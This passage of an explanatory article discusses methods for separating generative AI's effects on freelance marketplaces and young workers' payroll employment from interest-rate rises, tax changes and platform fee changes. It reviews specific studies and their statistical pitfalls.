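# Separating AI's effects on work, online content and web traffic from interest rates, platform changes and other shocks

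## Why a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to a written request. It reached a mass public in 2022, mainly through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November. Economists and web analysts have since tried to measure its effects on paid work, what people post online and website traffic. Several raw figures have fallen, including the numbers of freelance writing adverts, questions on programming forums and entry-level software jobs.

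A before-and-after comparison combines AI's effect with the effects of any other changes that influenced the figures. Subtracting the number of adverts in early 2022 from the number in late 2023 measures AI's effect only if nothing else that affects adverts changed in between. But over that period central banks raised interest rates sharply, technology companies ended their pandemic hiring spree, US firms lost a tax advantage on software development, and online platforms changed their rules. Much of this affected software, media and design, the same fields in which language models and image generators are most useful.

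### What else changed, and when

- 2020 to 2022: the pandemic technology boom and its reversal. Lockdowns moved shopping, meetings and office work online, and technology firms hired to match. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payroll records, found that among workers aged 22 to 25 the occupations most exposed to AI gained ground on the least exposed until about mid-2020 and lost it from then on, more than two years before ChatGPT.
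- January 2022: the end of immediate deduction under Section 174 of the US tax code. A 2017 law had scheduled the change. As the Congressional Research Service (2022) explained to members of Congress, companies now had to spread the cost of research over five years if they did the work at home and fifteen if they did it abroad. Software development counts as research here. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent $1 million on American developers had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year (a fifth of the cost, halved because the rule treats the spending as starting mid-year) and owed tax on $900,000.
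- 16 March 2022: the first US rate rise. The Federal Reserve (2022), the US central bank, lifted its target range from near zero to between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent.
- April 2022: DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator.
- 28 April 2022: the first Swedish rate rise, from zero to 0.25 per cent, which Sweden's central bank announced in the Riksbank's *Repo rate raised to 0.25 per cent*.
- June 2022: GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes lines of computer code, became generally available.
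- July 2022: Midjourney, a second popular image generator, opened to the public.
- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT.
- May 2024: AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows among its search results, often above the links, reached users in the United States.

The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* lists eleven rate increases between March 2022 and July 2023, which took the target range to between 5.25 and 5.5 per cent. Six of the eleven, and 3.75 of the 5.25 percentage points, came before ChatGPT. Rates then fell from September 2024 to December 2025 and rose again in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). That last rise brought them back to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, the same range as on the day ChatGPT was released. Congress also reversed the tax change, restoring immediate deduction for domestic research for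 tax years after 2024, according to the US National Science Foundation's notice *Section 174 updates*. These reversals help separate the causes, because if expensive credit or the tax rule had caused a fall in hiring, hiring should recover, perhaps slowly, once the cause weakens, whereas AI tools kept improving throughout.

Interest rates and AI are also partly linked. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for the September meeting mention market commentary that heavy borrowing to build AI infrastructure had helped push up yields on US government debt. An analyst who removes every effect of borrowing costs from 2026 data may therefore remove a small part of AI's effect too.

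AI also did not arrive on a single day. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that language models improved continuously before and after November 2022, so ChatGPT's launch marks a jump in public awareness and use but not in what the models could do. Employers also hire partly on what they expect the tools to do later. The sensible starting date for illustrators, who competed with DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, is months earlier than for copywriters.

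### The comparison group and the basic equation

An effect of AI is the difference between what happened and the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same people, firms or sites without the AI system. Nobody can observe 2023 without ChatGPT, for example, so researchers have to estimate the counterfactual. A *confounder* is something other than AI that changes at the same time and affects the same outcome, and it can bias this estimate. Both conditions must hold, so higher interest rates are a plausible confounder for the hiring of software developers but a very unlikely one for the number of questions on a cooking forum.

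The most common stand-in is a comparison group. Researchers use one in a method called *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the comparison group's change over time from the affected group's change. In the invented example below, exposed job postings advertise work that a language model can do, such as copywriting, and unexposed postings advertise work that it cannot, such as plumbing. Both start at 100 in January 2022 and are measured again at the end of 2023.

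| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed postings | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Unexposed postings | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Difference | 0 | −15 | −15 |

When exposed postings fall from 100 to 70 and unexposed postings fall from 100 to 85, a before-and-after comparison attributes the whole loss of 30 to AI. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 15 that unexposed postings also lost, as a measure of general conditions, and attributes the remaining 15 to AI. Some studies express the same gap as a ratio, with exposed postings 18 per cent below the 85 they would have reached had they fallen only as much as unexposed postings.

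Researchers usually estimate the gap with a regression, which in its basic form is:

outcome = unit effect + period effect + β × (exposed × after)

A unit is whatever the researcher follows over time, such as an occupation, a firm or a website. The unit effect is that unit's usual level, and the period effect is whatever moved all units together in a given month or year. The last bracket equals 1 for exposed units after the AI system arrived and 0 otherwise, so β is the extra change in the exposed group. In the example, both unit effects are 100 and the period effect is −15, so the unexposed group ends at 100 − 15 = 85. The exposed group ends at 100 − 15 + β = 70, so β is −15. With real data there are thousands of units and an error term for unexplained variation, but the logic is the same.

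Economists call the unit and period terms *fixed effects* because they absorb everything that is constant within a unit or common to all units in a period. Copywriting adverts may always outnumber plumbing adverts, and a recession may cut both by the same amount, but neither affects β.

What does disturb β is a shock that hits the two groups unequally. The method rests on the assumption of *parallel trends*, that both groups would have moved alike without the AI system. Suppose that they would not have, and that the true causes behind the same figures were these:

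| Cause | Exposed postings | Unexposed postings |
|---|---|---|
| Rate rises | −20 | −10 |
| Losses everywhere | −5 | −5 |
| AI | −5 | 0 |
| Total | −30 | −15 |

AI's true effect is now −5, yet the regression still returns −15. The period effect has removed the 5 lost everywhere and the 10 that rate rises cost both groups. It cannot remove the further 10 that rate rises cost exposed work alone, and β picks that up. In general:

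estimate = AI's effect + (other change in exposed group − other change in unexposed group)

Here that is −5 + (−25 + 15) = −15. The error can also run the other way. If rate rises had reduced exposed work by 5 and unexposed work by 10, and both had lost another 5 for other reasons, AI's true effect would be −20 and the method would understate it. All of these explanations produce the same four numbers in the first table, so choosing between them requires outside information about how sensitive each kind of work was to each shock.

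More detailed fixed effects rule out some other explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for instance, run one version of their analysis with a separate effect for every firm in every month, which compares occupations within the same employer at the same time. This removes the effect of a firm-wide hiring freeze. But if a firm cuts its developers before its warehouse staff, a difference between the occupations remains, and it may have nothing to do with AI.

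### Ways to test the assumption

Parallel trends is a claim about a world without AI, so nobody can verify it directly, but researchers can check whether the groups were already moving differently before the AI system arrived. Such a difference is called a *pre-trend*. The usual tool for finding one is an *event study*, which makes a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each period before and after an event. Researchers pick a reference month, set the gap there to zero and plot the gap for every other month. In the invented example, suppose that unequal rate rises had already opened a gap of 6 points by October 2022. An event study with January as its reference month would show −6 for October, a month before ChatGPT existed, so at least part of the final 15 points would have had another source. Frank and colleagues report roughly this pattern in US unemployment claims, where the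 risk for exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022.

A flat trend before the launch is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out earlier shocks, because their effects can be delayed. A company that stops hiring in spring because of high borrowing costs loses staff only as people leave, so its headcount may start to fall in winter, at about the time a new chatbot appears. An event study would then show a flat line followed by a fall at the launch, even though borrowing costs caused the fall.

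If a trend was already visible before AI arrived, extending it forward and attributing only the excess to AI works only if the trend would have continued at the same rate, which depends on its cause. If exposed jobs were falling back from a pandemic boom, the fall should stop once they reach their old level, but a fall caused by a lasting shift in demand might go on for years.

A *placebo test* repeats the same analysis on a date or group that AI could not have affected, so a clear effect there points to a confounder. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, point out that job postings for exposed occupations also dropped more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason. That suggests that exposed work reacts more strongly to economic trouble in general. The result may not carry over from postings to jobs, though.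 In the payroll records, young workers in exposed occupations did relatively well during the pandemic. Frank and colleagues also found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations fell further below that of other occupations in 2020 and 2021, probably because office staff could work from home.

AI can also affect the comparison group, and this effect, called a *spillover*, biases the comparison. Suppose both groups start with 100 postings and nothing changes except AI. AI removes 10 exposed postings, and clients spend some of the savings on filming, which adds 4 unexposed ones. Exposed postings fall to 90 and unexposed postings rise to 104, so difference-in-differences gives an estimate of −14 when the true loss of exposed postings is 10. If AI instead removed 4 unexposed postings, the estimate would be −6. The period effect absorbs any gain or loss that AI causes equally in both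 groups, so the estimate omits it. Difference-in-differences therefore measures how much worse exposed work did than other work, not AI's effect on the number of jobs in the economy.

### How researchers decide which work is exposed

To calculate the bracket in the equation, researchers must decide which occupations count as exposed. Most studies use an *AI exposure* score, which is based on how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up, not on actual use.

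The score that recurs most often comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, who worked at OpenAI, the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, and sorted tasks into three classes:

- E0, no exposure: a language model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
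- E1, direct exposure: access to a model through ChatGPT or a similar interface could at least halve the time the task takes, at equal quality.
- E2, exposure with added software: the model alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

Three scores combine the classes. The α score is the share of E1 tasks. The β score (unrelated to the β in the regression) adds half of the E2 share, and the ζ score adds all of it. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, three E1 and four E2, scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Tasks that O\*NET lists as core count double in the occupation scores. On the β score, about 80 per cent of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent are in occupations with more than half exposed.

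Researchers and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI applied the scheme, and so did GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure (E1) about 81 per cent of the time, but each marked about 15 per cent of tasks as E1, and two raters who did so at random would agree roughly three times in four. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22 for α, against 0.59 for β. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their human raters knew language models well but most of the occupations poorly, and that barbers come out as fairly exposed.

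Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, went by abilities instead of tasks. Their earlier index linked ten uses of AI, among them image recognition, translation and strategy games, to 52 human abilities, from oral comprehension to a steady hand. Crowd workers rated how closely each use relates to each ability, and the sum of an ability's ten ratings is its score. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average over abilities:

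exposure = sum of (ability score × prevalence × importance) ÷ sum of (prevalence × importance)

Prevalence and importance describe how much the occupation draws on the ability, again according to O\*NET. For the language-model version, Felten and colleagues set the weight of the nine other uses to zero. Telemarketers and university teachers of literature, languages and history rank highest in this version. Its scores correlate at 0.979 with the old ones, which also counted games and image recognition, so the index seems to measure something broader than language models.

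Exposed jobs look a lot like office jobs. In both indices, exposure rises with wages. Eloundou and colleagues also compared exposure with O\*NET's five levels of job preparation. No workers at the lowest level are in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed, compared with 34.5 per cent at the fourth level and 26.5 per cent at the fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues split occupations into five groups by exposure. In the least exposed group, they found no occupation where more than 35 per cent of workers have a degree, and only two that people can do from home. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, about 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2 per cent in the least exposed fifth.

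A study that compares exposed with unexposed occupations also compares programmers and analysts with builders and cleaners. Anything that happened to well-paid, educated, remote-capable staff after 2022 can affect β, including the return from remote work, disrupted schooling and the end of the technology boom. Whether higher interest rates hit exposed occupations harder is less clear than the invented example suggests. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the exposed sectors are the most sensitive to the cost of capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using an index of how strongly past rate changes moved employment in each occupation, found that exposed occupations are less sensitive to rates on average, since construction is very sensitive and barely exposed to AI. They add that the index uses shocks from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the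 2022 rate rises affected office work.

Controlling for these characteristics helps only if they are pure confounders, and education may not be one. Language models are strongest on the codified knowledge that formal schooling teaches, so a high share of graduates may be part of why AI affects an occupation. Controlling for education would then remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues add this control, their estimate for young workers falls by about half, and they treat the estimates with and without it as the two ends of a range.

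## Freelance marketplaces: comparing exposed and less exposed work

Some of the earliest measurements of AI's effect on paid work come from freelance platforms, where clients post small remote jobs and freelancers compete for them. Upwork, one of the largest, lists jobs ranging from data entry and translation to software. An employer who needs fewer copywriters has to wait for resignations or pay for dismissals, but a client on Upwork can stop posting jobs, so an effect that takes years to reach payrolls may appear on a platform within weeks. Platforms also record every job with its date, category and often its price, so researchers can count outcomes directly and sort jobs into those more and less exposed to AI.

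The same flexibility makes platforms sensitive to other shocks. A client who loses funding can stop posting jobs as quickly as one who starts using ChatGPT instead, and every study below uses data that overlap with the US interest rate rises of 2022.

### Writers and illustrators on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used public profiles and job histories to follow about 80,000 Upwork freelancers month by month from January 2022 to April 2023. They treated freelancers who write, edit or proofread as the group exposed to ChatGPT, because writing ranks among the five most exposed occupations in the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and "GPT writing" was by far the most common Google search pairing the chatbot with a type of work. The comparison group was freelancers in other occupations, except design and art,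 which image generators had already reached. The regression included fixed effects for each freelancer and each month and controlled for ratings and past work.

After ChatGPT's release, writers' new jobs per month fell by 2 per cent relative to the comparison group, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, and the gap between them grew in the months after it.

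Hui and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, treating designers, image editors and artists as the exposed group and excluding writers. The exposed group's jobs fell by 2.1 per cent and its earnings by 5.2 per cent. Because the launches in the two analyses came at different times and affected different people, a single coincidental shock is less likely to explain both results.

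The timing of the image test weakens that argument, though Hui and colleagues do not discuss it. They count the months after April 2022 as exposed, and the first US rate rise came in March. If young companies began to spend less on logos and illustrations when credit tightened, designers would have lost work at almost the same time. The data start in January 2022, which leaves too few earlier months to show whether designers were already falling behind.

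Two further checks have similar limits. To remove seasonal patterns, Hui and colleagues compared exposed freelancers with themselves in the same months a year earlier and often found larger falls. But this check leaves out the other occupations, so a general slump in freelance spending as interest rates rose would enlarge the falls. The researchers also matched exposed and comparison freelancers on past income, past employment, education, badges, success rate and hourly rate, which generally strengthened the results. But the badges, success rates and hourly rates date from April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT may already have changed them.

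Hui and colleagues collected all the profiles in April 2023, so anyone who had closed an account by then is missing. Suppose that 100 writers each earned $200 a month, and that because of ChatGPT 20 of them lost all their clients and the other 80 lost 5 per cent of their income. If the 20 closed their accounts, the remaining profiles would show a fall of 5 per cent, while the true fall would be 24 per cent. This *survivor bias* makes the effect look too small here, but it would make it look too large if struggling freelancers in the comparison group left more often. The sample also keeps only people who offered services in a single occupation, about 85 per cent of the total, so a writer who had added a service in another occupation by April 2023 is missing too.

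Hui and colleagues suggest that their estimate is a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably affected the comparison occupations too, only less. This holds if ChatGPT reduced work in those occupations, but not if they gained work, for instance because web developers worked faster with the chatbot and won more jobs.

### Counting 1.6 million job postings

Another research team counted jobs instead of tracking individual people, using 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023 on a publicly traded platform with more than 70 million registered users. Clients label each job with skill tags. After setting aside image work, the team used a language model and a clustering algorithm to group jobs with similar tags into 1,082 submarkets. They matched each tag to the most similar occupation in Felten and colleagues' exposure index and averaged the exposure scores within each submarket.

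The team report that, after ChatGPT's release, postings in the exposed submarkets fell by 22.1 per cent relative to the others, bids by 16.8 per cent and the value of completed contracts by 31.5 per cent. Because postings fell more than bids, the average job attracted more bidders. Some freelancers, mostly those with good ratings and earnings, also moved towards programming work.

The comparison group is small. The team set the cut-off at the median score of the occupations that matched at least one tag, but most work on the platform produces text or code, so 917 of the 1,082 submarkets lie above it. The other 165 averaged about half as many monthly postings as the exposed ones before any adjustment. Matching submarkets of similar size hardly changed the result, but the matched sample has 952 submarkets, so it still compares at least 787 exposed ones with at most 165 others. Splitting the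 submarkets into thirds by exposure gives more reassuring evidence. Compared with the least exposed third, postings fell more in the most exposed third than in the middle one, as they should if AI caused the fall.

The team also ran a placebo test that was designed to catch end-of-year effects but gives some evidence about interest rates. They pretended that ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2021 and used data only up to August 2022. Postings in exposed submarkets showed no clear change, even though the Federal Reserve raised rates four times in that period. If rate rises had hurt exposed freelance work more than other work, some of the damage should have been visible by then. However, the margin of error includes a fall of about 8 per cent, and clients may have reacted to rate rises after August 2022.

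Unlike Hui and colleagues, the team found no significant change in image-related postings, bids or contract value, whether they measured from July 2022 or from ChatGPT's release. The estimate for postings after July is almost exactly zero, but its margin of error is about 8 per cent either way, so it does not rule out a fall of 2 per cent.

An early version of this study, from 2023, had a much smaller headline figure, an average fall of 3.87 per cent, which Hui and colleagues cite as close to their own result. According to Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, that version selected the affected work by hand, mainly writing services. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, summarise its main result as a fall in transactions for the gigs and freelancers directly exposed. The current version sorts the whole platform by exposure score, and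 its headline figure is for postings. Much of the jump from about 4 to 22 per cent therefore probably comes from changes in what the team counted and how they grouped it, rather than from growth in the effect.

### From log coefficients to percentages

Most of these studies measure outcomes in logarithms, because a small change in a logarithm is close to a percentage change. A coefficient of −0.02 means a fall of about 2 per cent. For larger coefficients the shortcut fails, and the exact conversion is:

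percentage change = (e^coefficient − 1) × 100

The team behind the 1.6 million postings read their coefficients directly as percentages, which overstates each fall.

| Outcome | Coefficient | Read directly | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postings | −0.221 | −22.1% | −19.8% |
| Bids | −0.168 | −16.8% | −15.5% |
| Contract value | −0.315 | −31.5% | −27.0% |

Using the converted percentage also lowers the estimate of lost business across the exposed submarkets, from the team's figure of about $10.3 million a year to about $8.3 million.

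Months with no activity cause a deeper problem. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add one to every value and use log(y + 1). The result then depends on the size of the numbers. A submarket that goes from 100 postings to 80 gives a change of −0.221, which converts correctly to a fall of 20 per cent. One that goes from a single posting to none gives −0.693, which converts to a fall of 50 per cent, although the true fall is 100 per cent.

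When the outcome is money, the result from log(y + 1) also depends on the unit. If ten submarkets each trade $200 a month and one drops to zero while the others stay the same, total trade falls by 10 per cent. The average change in log(y + 1) is −0.53 if trade is measured in dollars, which converts to a fall of 41 per cent, but −0.11 if it is measured in hundreds of dollars, a fall of about 10 per cent. The 27 per cent for contract value therefore cannot be read as a simple percentage change either.

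The estimate for postings is more reliable. The team also fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that can handle zeros without adding one. Its coefficient is −0.189 for submarkets outside programming, a fall of about 17 per cent, and almost the same for programming.

Zeros distort the Upwork result in the opposite direction. Hui and colleagues used the *inverse hyperbolic sine*, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers and is defined at zero. A month without a job counts as 0 and a month with one job as 0.88. If freelancers find exactly one job in 12 of every 100 months and none in the rest, the average is 0.106. If the 12 months drop to 10.8, the average falls by 0.011, which looks like a fall of 1 per cent although jobs have fallen by a tenth.

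Hui and colleagues split the fall in freelance writers' jobs into two parts. The chance that a writer started any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they put at about 10 per cent of its usual level. Writers who did find work in a month started about 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together these imply that the average number of new jobs per writer fell by roughly 14 per cent (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86). This is only approximate, since the writers who find work differ from month to month, but it suggests that the widely quoted 2 per cent greatly understates their loss.

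### The choice of comparison work

Teutloff and colleagues show how much an estimate can depend on the comparison group. They used several million job postings from January 2021 to September 2023 on a leading platform that asked to remain anonymous, and grouped them into 116 skill clusters. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, they labelled each cluster, and where their own judgement differed from the model's they kept their own. The labels were:

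- substitutable, where a language model can replace the freelancer (12 clusters, such as writing and translation);
- complementary, where it can help the freelancer (59 clusters);
- unaffected (45 clusters), which served as the comparison group.

Postings in the substitutable clusters fell by 7 per cent, and by 25 per cent relative to the unaffected clusters. Together, these figures imply that postings in the unaffected clusters grew by about a quarter (0.93 ÷ 0.75 = 1.24). Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from that growth, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that both groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. The estimate is also too large if clients who saved money on writing spent it on unaffected work.

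The pattern of changes within the clusters fits an AI explanation better than a general downturn. Writing for property listings fell by 52 per cent and writing for "About Us" pages by 59 per cent, while translation between western European languages fell by 23 per cent. The losses were concentrated in jobs of up to three weeks. Complementary work showed no significant change overall, but postings for AI-powered chatbots nearly tripled and machine-learning jobs grew by 24 per cent. Tighter credit could reduce short jobs in general, but it is hard to see why it would reduce work on "About Us" pages more than almost any other work. Some of the growth in chatbot work, however, is new demand that ChatGPT created.

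Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) used a different comparison in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, published in *Management Science*. They built 15 clusters from the skills that clients tend to request together, and sorted them into writing work that is easy to automate, image work and manual-intensive work, according to Teutloff and colleagues. Postings for writing and for images both fell relative to manual-intensive work. The result for images supports Hui and colleagues' finding and conflicts with the study of 1.6 million postings.

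Qiao and colleagues followed freelancers from May 2022 to October 2023, leaving out November and December 2022. They compared translators and web developers with freelancers in construction design, a field where ChatGPT had little use, after pairing people with similar experience, past jobs, prices and ratings. Translators' jobs fell by 9.0 per cent and their earnings by 29.7 per cent. Web developers' jobs rose by 6.4 per cent and their earnings by 66.5 per cent. They converted their coefficients to percentages with the exact formula, but most freelancers had no job in a typical month, so the problem with zeros also affects the earnings figures.

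They then extended the comparison to eleven more markets. Business writing and language tutoring lost work, and the other nine gained it. Photography had the largest gain in jobs, at 24 per cent (a coefficient of 0.214), and photographers' earnings appear to have nearly tripled. ChatGPT probably didn't cause these gains. A more likely explanation is that construction design was shrinking, since building is very sensitive to interest rates.

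The choice of comparison could change whether a market appears to have gained or lost jobs. If photography were the benchmark, translators' jobs would show a fall of about 26 per cent instead of 9, and web developers' jobs a fall of about 14 per cent instead of a rise. These figures are rough because Qiao and colleagues matched each market with a different set of construction designers, and photography may have had its own boom. But they would bring the result for web development closer to that of the study of 1.6 million postings, in which programming jobs fell about as much as other exposed work.

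The same doubt applies to the theory Qiao and colleagues built on their results. In their model, AI completes a share *a* of the tasks in a job. This cuts the freelancer's cost from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c* but also shrinks the market, because more clients do the work themselves. Freelancers gain from better AI until *a* reaches an "inflection point", and lose from every improvement after that. As evidence, they estimated a separate effect for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and found that fields such as information security and financial planning gained at first and then lost some of the gain. The later losses are only weakly significant, and a construction market that slumped and then began to recover would produce the same pattern.

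### Price and skill in clients' choices

Siddiq and Zhang's *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026) covers the longest period, with data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. It uses the share of tasks that a language model alone could speed up as a continuous exposure score, and compares the most exposed category, translation, with a category that has no exposure. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts fell by about 7.0 per cent more in translation than in the unexposed category, and by 9.6 per cent more in the last four quarters.

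Those four quarters came after US interest rates had begun to fall, so expensive credit is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

Siddiq and Zhang mainly wanted to know whether clients had changed how they choose freelancers. They sorted the information in each profile into four blocks: self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. For each quarter, they trained a model to predict a freelancer's number of contracts from these blocks. They then calculated each block's *Shapley value*, which is how much the block moved the prediction, averaged over every order in which the four could enter the model. They used these values as outcomes in a difference-in-differences regression.

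In the most exposed category, the contribution of the three blocks that signal skill fell by 7.8 per cent in total, and the contribution of price rose by 1.1 per cent. This is partly arithmetic, because the four contributions must add up to predicted demand, so some must fall when demand falls. The informative part is that the fall was spread almost evenly over the three skill blocks while the contribution of price rose.

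More direct tests gave similar results. Freelancers with strong skill signals won more contracts than the rest, but this lead shrank by about 6 per cent more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, although this shift is statistically clear only in the last four quarters. Siddiq and Zhang call this *commoditisation*. If AI makes the work of weak and strong freelancers more alike, clients have less reason to pay extra for the strong ones. This fits earlier findings that successful freelancers lost at least as much as others (Hui and colleagues) and that experienced translators lost more than inexperienced ones (Qiao and colleagues).

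The data have a version of the survivor problem. Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026 and kept those with at least one contract in 2022, so freelancers who closed their accounts in the three years after ChatGPT's release are missing. Some of the freelancers in the sample would have stopped taking contracts anyway. If translators stop sooner than music producers, for example, the gap between exposed and less exposed work would widen even if AI had no effect.

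The descriptions and hourly rates also date from 2026, so a translator who lost clients in 2023 and then cut the rate counts as cheap even in the quarters before the cut. Siddiq and Zhang reply that rates vary far more between freelancers than over time. The importance of price was also already changing in the exposed categories before ChatGPT, though only by about a seventh as much as afterwards.

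### Why the estimates run from 2 to 25 per cent

The studies measure different things, as the table shows. All figures are changes relative to the comparison group after ChatGPT's release.

| Study | What it counts | Comparison | Data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | jobs per writer | other occupations | Jan 2022 – Apr 2023 | −2% as published, about −14% from its two parts |
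| Siddiq and Zhang | contracts per freelancer, most exposed category | unexposed categories | Jan 2021 – Mar 2026 | −7% |
| Qiao and colleagues | jobs per translator | construction design | May 2022 – Oct 2023 | −9% |
| Study of 1.6 million postings | postings per submarket | less exposed submarkets | Sep 2021 – Aug 2023 | −20% |
| Qiao and colleagues | filled writing jobs, whole market | construction design | Jan 2022 – Oct 2023 | −24% |
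| Teutloff and colleagues | postings per skill cluster | unaffected clusters | Jan 2021 – Sep 2023 | −25% |

Studies that follow individual freelancers report smaller declines than studies that count jobs across a market. Qiao and colleagues measured both for business writing, using the same platform and comparison field. Jobs per writer fell by about 8 per cent, and filled jobs across the market fell by 24 per cent. Individual averages leave out freelancers who have left, and the many months without work shrink any estimate on a logarithmic scale. A market-wide count avoids both problems, but it also includes the loss of jobs that newcomers would have won.

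The estimated effect also depends on the period studied. Hui and colleagues' Upwork data end five months after ChatGPT's release, and nearly every study that estimated the effect month by month found that it grew.

Market-wide counts are the better guide to demand for writing and translation. Three of them, with different comparison groups, put the fall in exposed work at between 20 and 25 per cent within a year. Their shared weakness is that they measure a shortfall against other freelance work. The absolute fall can be much smaller. Teutloff and colleagues, for example, found a fall of 7 per cent.

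### Changes in the platforms' own rules

Changes to a platform's fees and rules can affect the same counts that researchers use to measure AI's effects. Until May 2023 Upwork kept 20 per cent of the first $500 that a freelancer earned from a client, 10 per cent of earnings between $500 and $10,000, and 5 per cent above that. It then switched to a flat 10 per cent, and in May 2025 to a rate between zero and 15 per cent that varies by contract. Freelancers also pay to bid, using credits called Connects. A higher price per bid would reduce the number of bids but should have little effect on how many jobs clients post, so postings are the safer measure.

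Hui and colleagues' data end just before the flat fee began. Qiao and colleagues, whose data run to October 2023, do not name their platform, but its twelve categories match those that Siddiq and Zhang list for Upwork. If it is Upwork, the flat fee began in the middle of the post-ChatGPT period that Qiao and colleagues study.

The new fee favoured low-priced jobs over expensive ones. The average translation job in the data paid about $320 and the average construction design job about $705. On a first job for a new client, the change would have raised take-home pay by 12.5 per cent for the translator and about 8.5 per cent for the designer. If anything, this would have made translation more attractive and hidden part of AI's effect. The monthly estimates also show no jump. Translators were already behind in January 2023, and the gap was about the same in May as in April.

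The study by Siddiq and Zhang covers both fee changes, and the second came in the first of the four late quarters with the largest effects they found. If Upwork charged more in crowded categories such as translation, the fee would account for some of the increase from 7.0 to 9.6 per cent. They also cannot see how Upwork ranked freelancers in its search results. If the platform had begun to rank cheaper freelancers higher, clients would have hired more of them even if they valued skill as much as before.

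## Payroll records: young workers, AI exposure and interest rates

Employers react more slowly than freelance clients, and often hire fewer people instead of dismissing anyone. Tracing such a change requires several years of records on workers' ages and occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained them from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US employees. The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It includes only firms that appear in every month, so that ADP's gains and losses of customers don't distort the counts. A smaller panel of firms goes back to January 2018.

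The researchers based their five exposure groups, or quintiles, on the β scores that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues. About 30 per cent of workers had no job title in the records, so where possible the researchers took it from the same worker's other months.

### The 19 per cent shortfall

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Had the exposed group kept pace, it would now stand at 1.10 times its starting level. It stands at 0.89 times that level:

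0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as the comparison group. This is a difference-in-differences estimate in ratio form, and nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group.

The two most exposed quintiles held about 57 per cent of this age group's jobs in November 2022. The 11 per cent fall in those jobs took about 6 points off the group's total employment (0.57 × 11), and 10 per cent growth in the other quintiles added back about 4 (0.43 × 10), so the total fell by only 2 per cent. Employment grew in every older age group, and none shows a comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations. In the whole sample, employment rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed quintile.

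Employment of young workers exposed to AI fell behind that of less exposed young workers because a gap in hiring rates opened after 2022. The exposed workers left their firms less often than before, and their departure rate fell at least as much as that of the less exposed group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts "early, descriptive indicators" and say they do not estimate a causal effect. Their most specific link to AI comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with the chatbot Claude by whether the user hands over a task (automation) or works on it with Claude (collaboration). In a regression that included automation, collaboration and total use, occupations one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on automation had employment growth about 10 points lower among 22–25-year-olds. Collaboration had no clear link with employment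 in that age group, and the link with automation faded among older workers.

Higher interest rates don't obviously explain that pattern. But the conversations date from well after the decline began, and the occupations in which people hand tasks to Claude may have been shrinking for other reasons.

### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

In January 2026, Iscenko and Curto Millet responded to an earlier version of the study, saying they doubted that employers could have replaced junior staff so quickly. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's model to outside developers only in March 2023 and launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies in August. Even in the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10 per cent of US firms with at least 250 employees planned to use AI to produce goods or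 services within the next six months.

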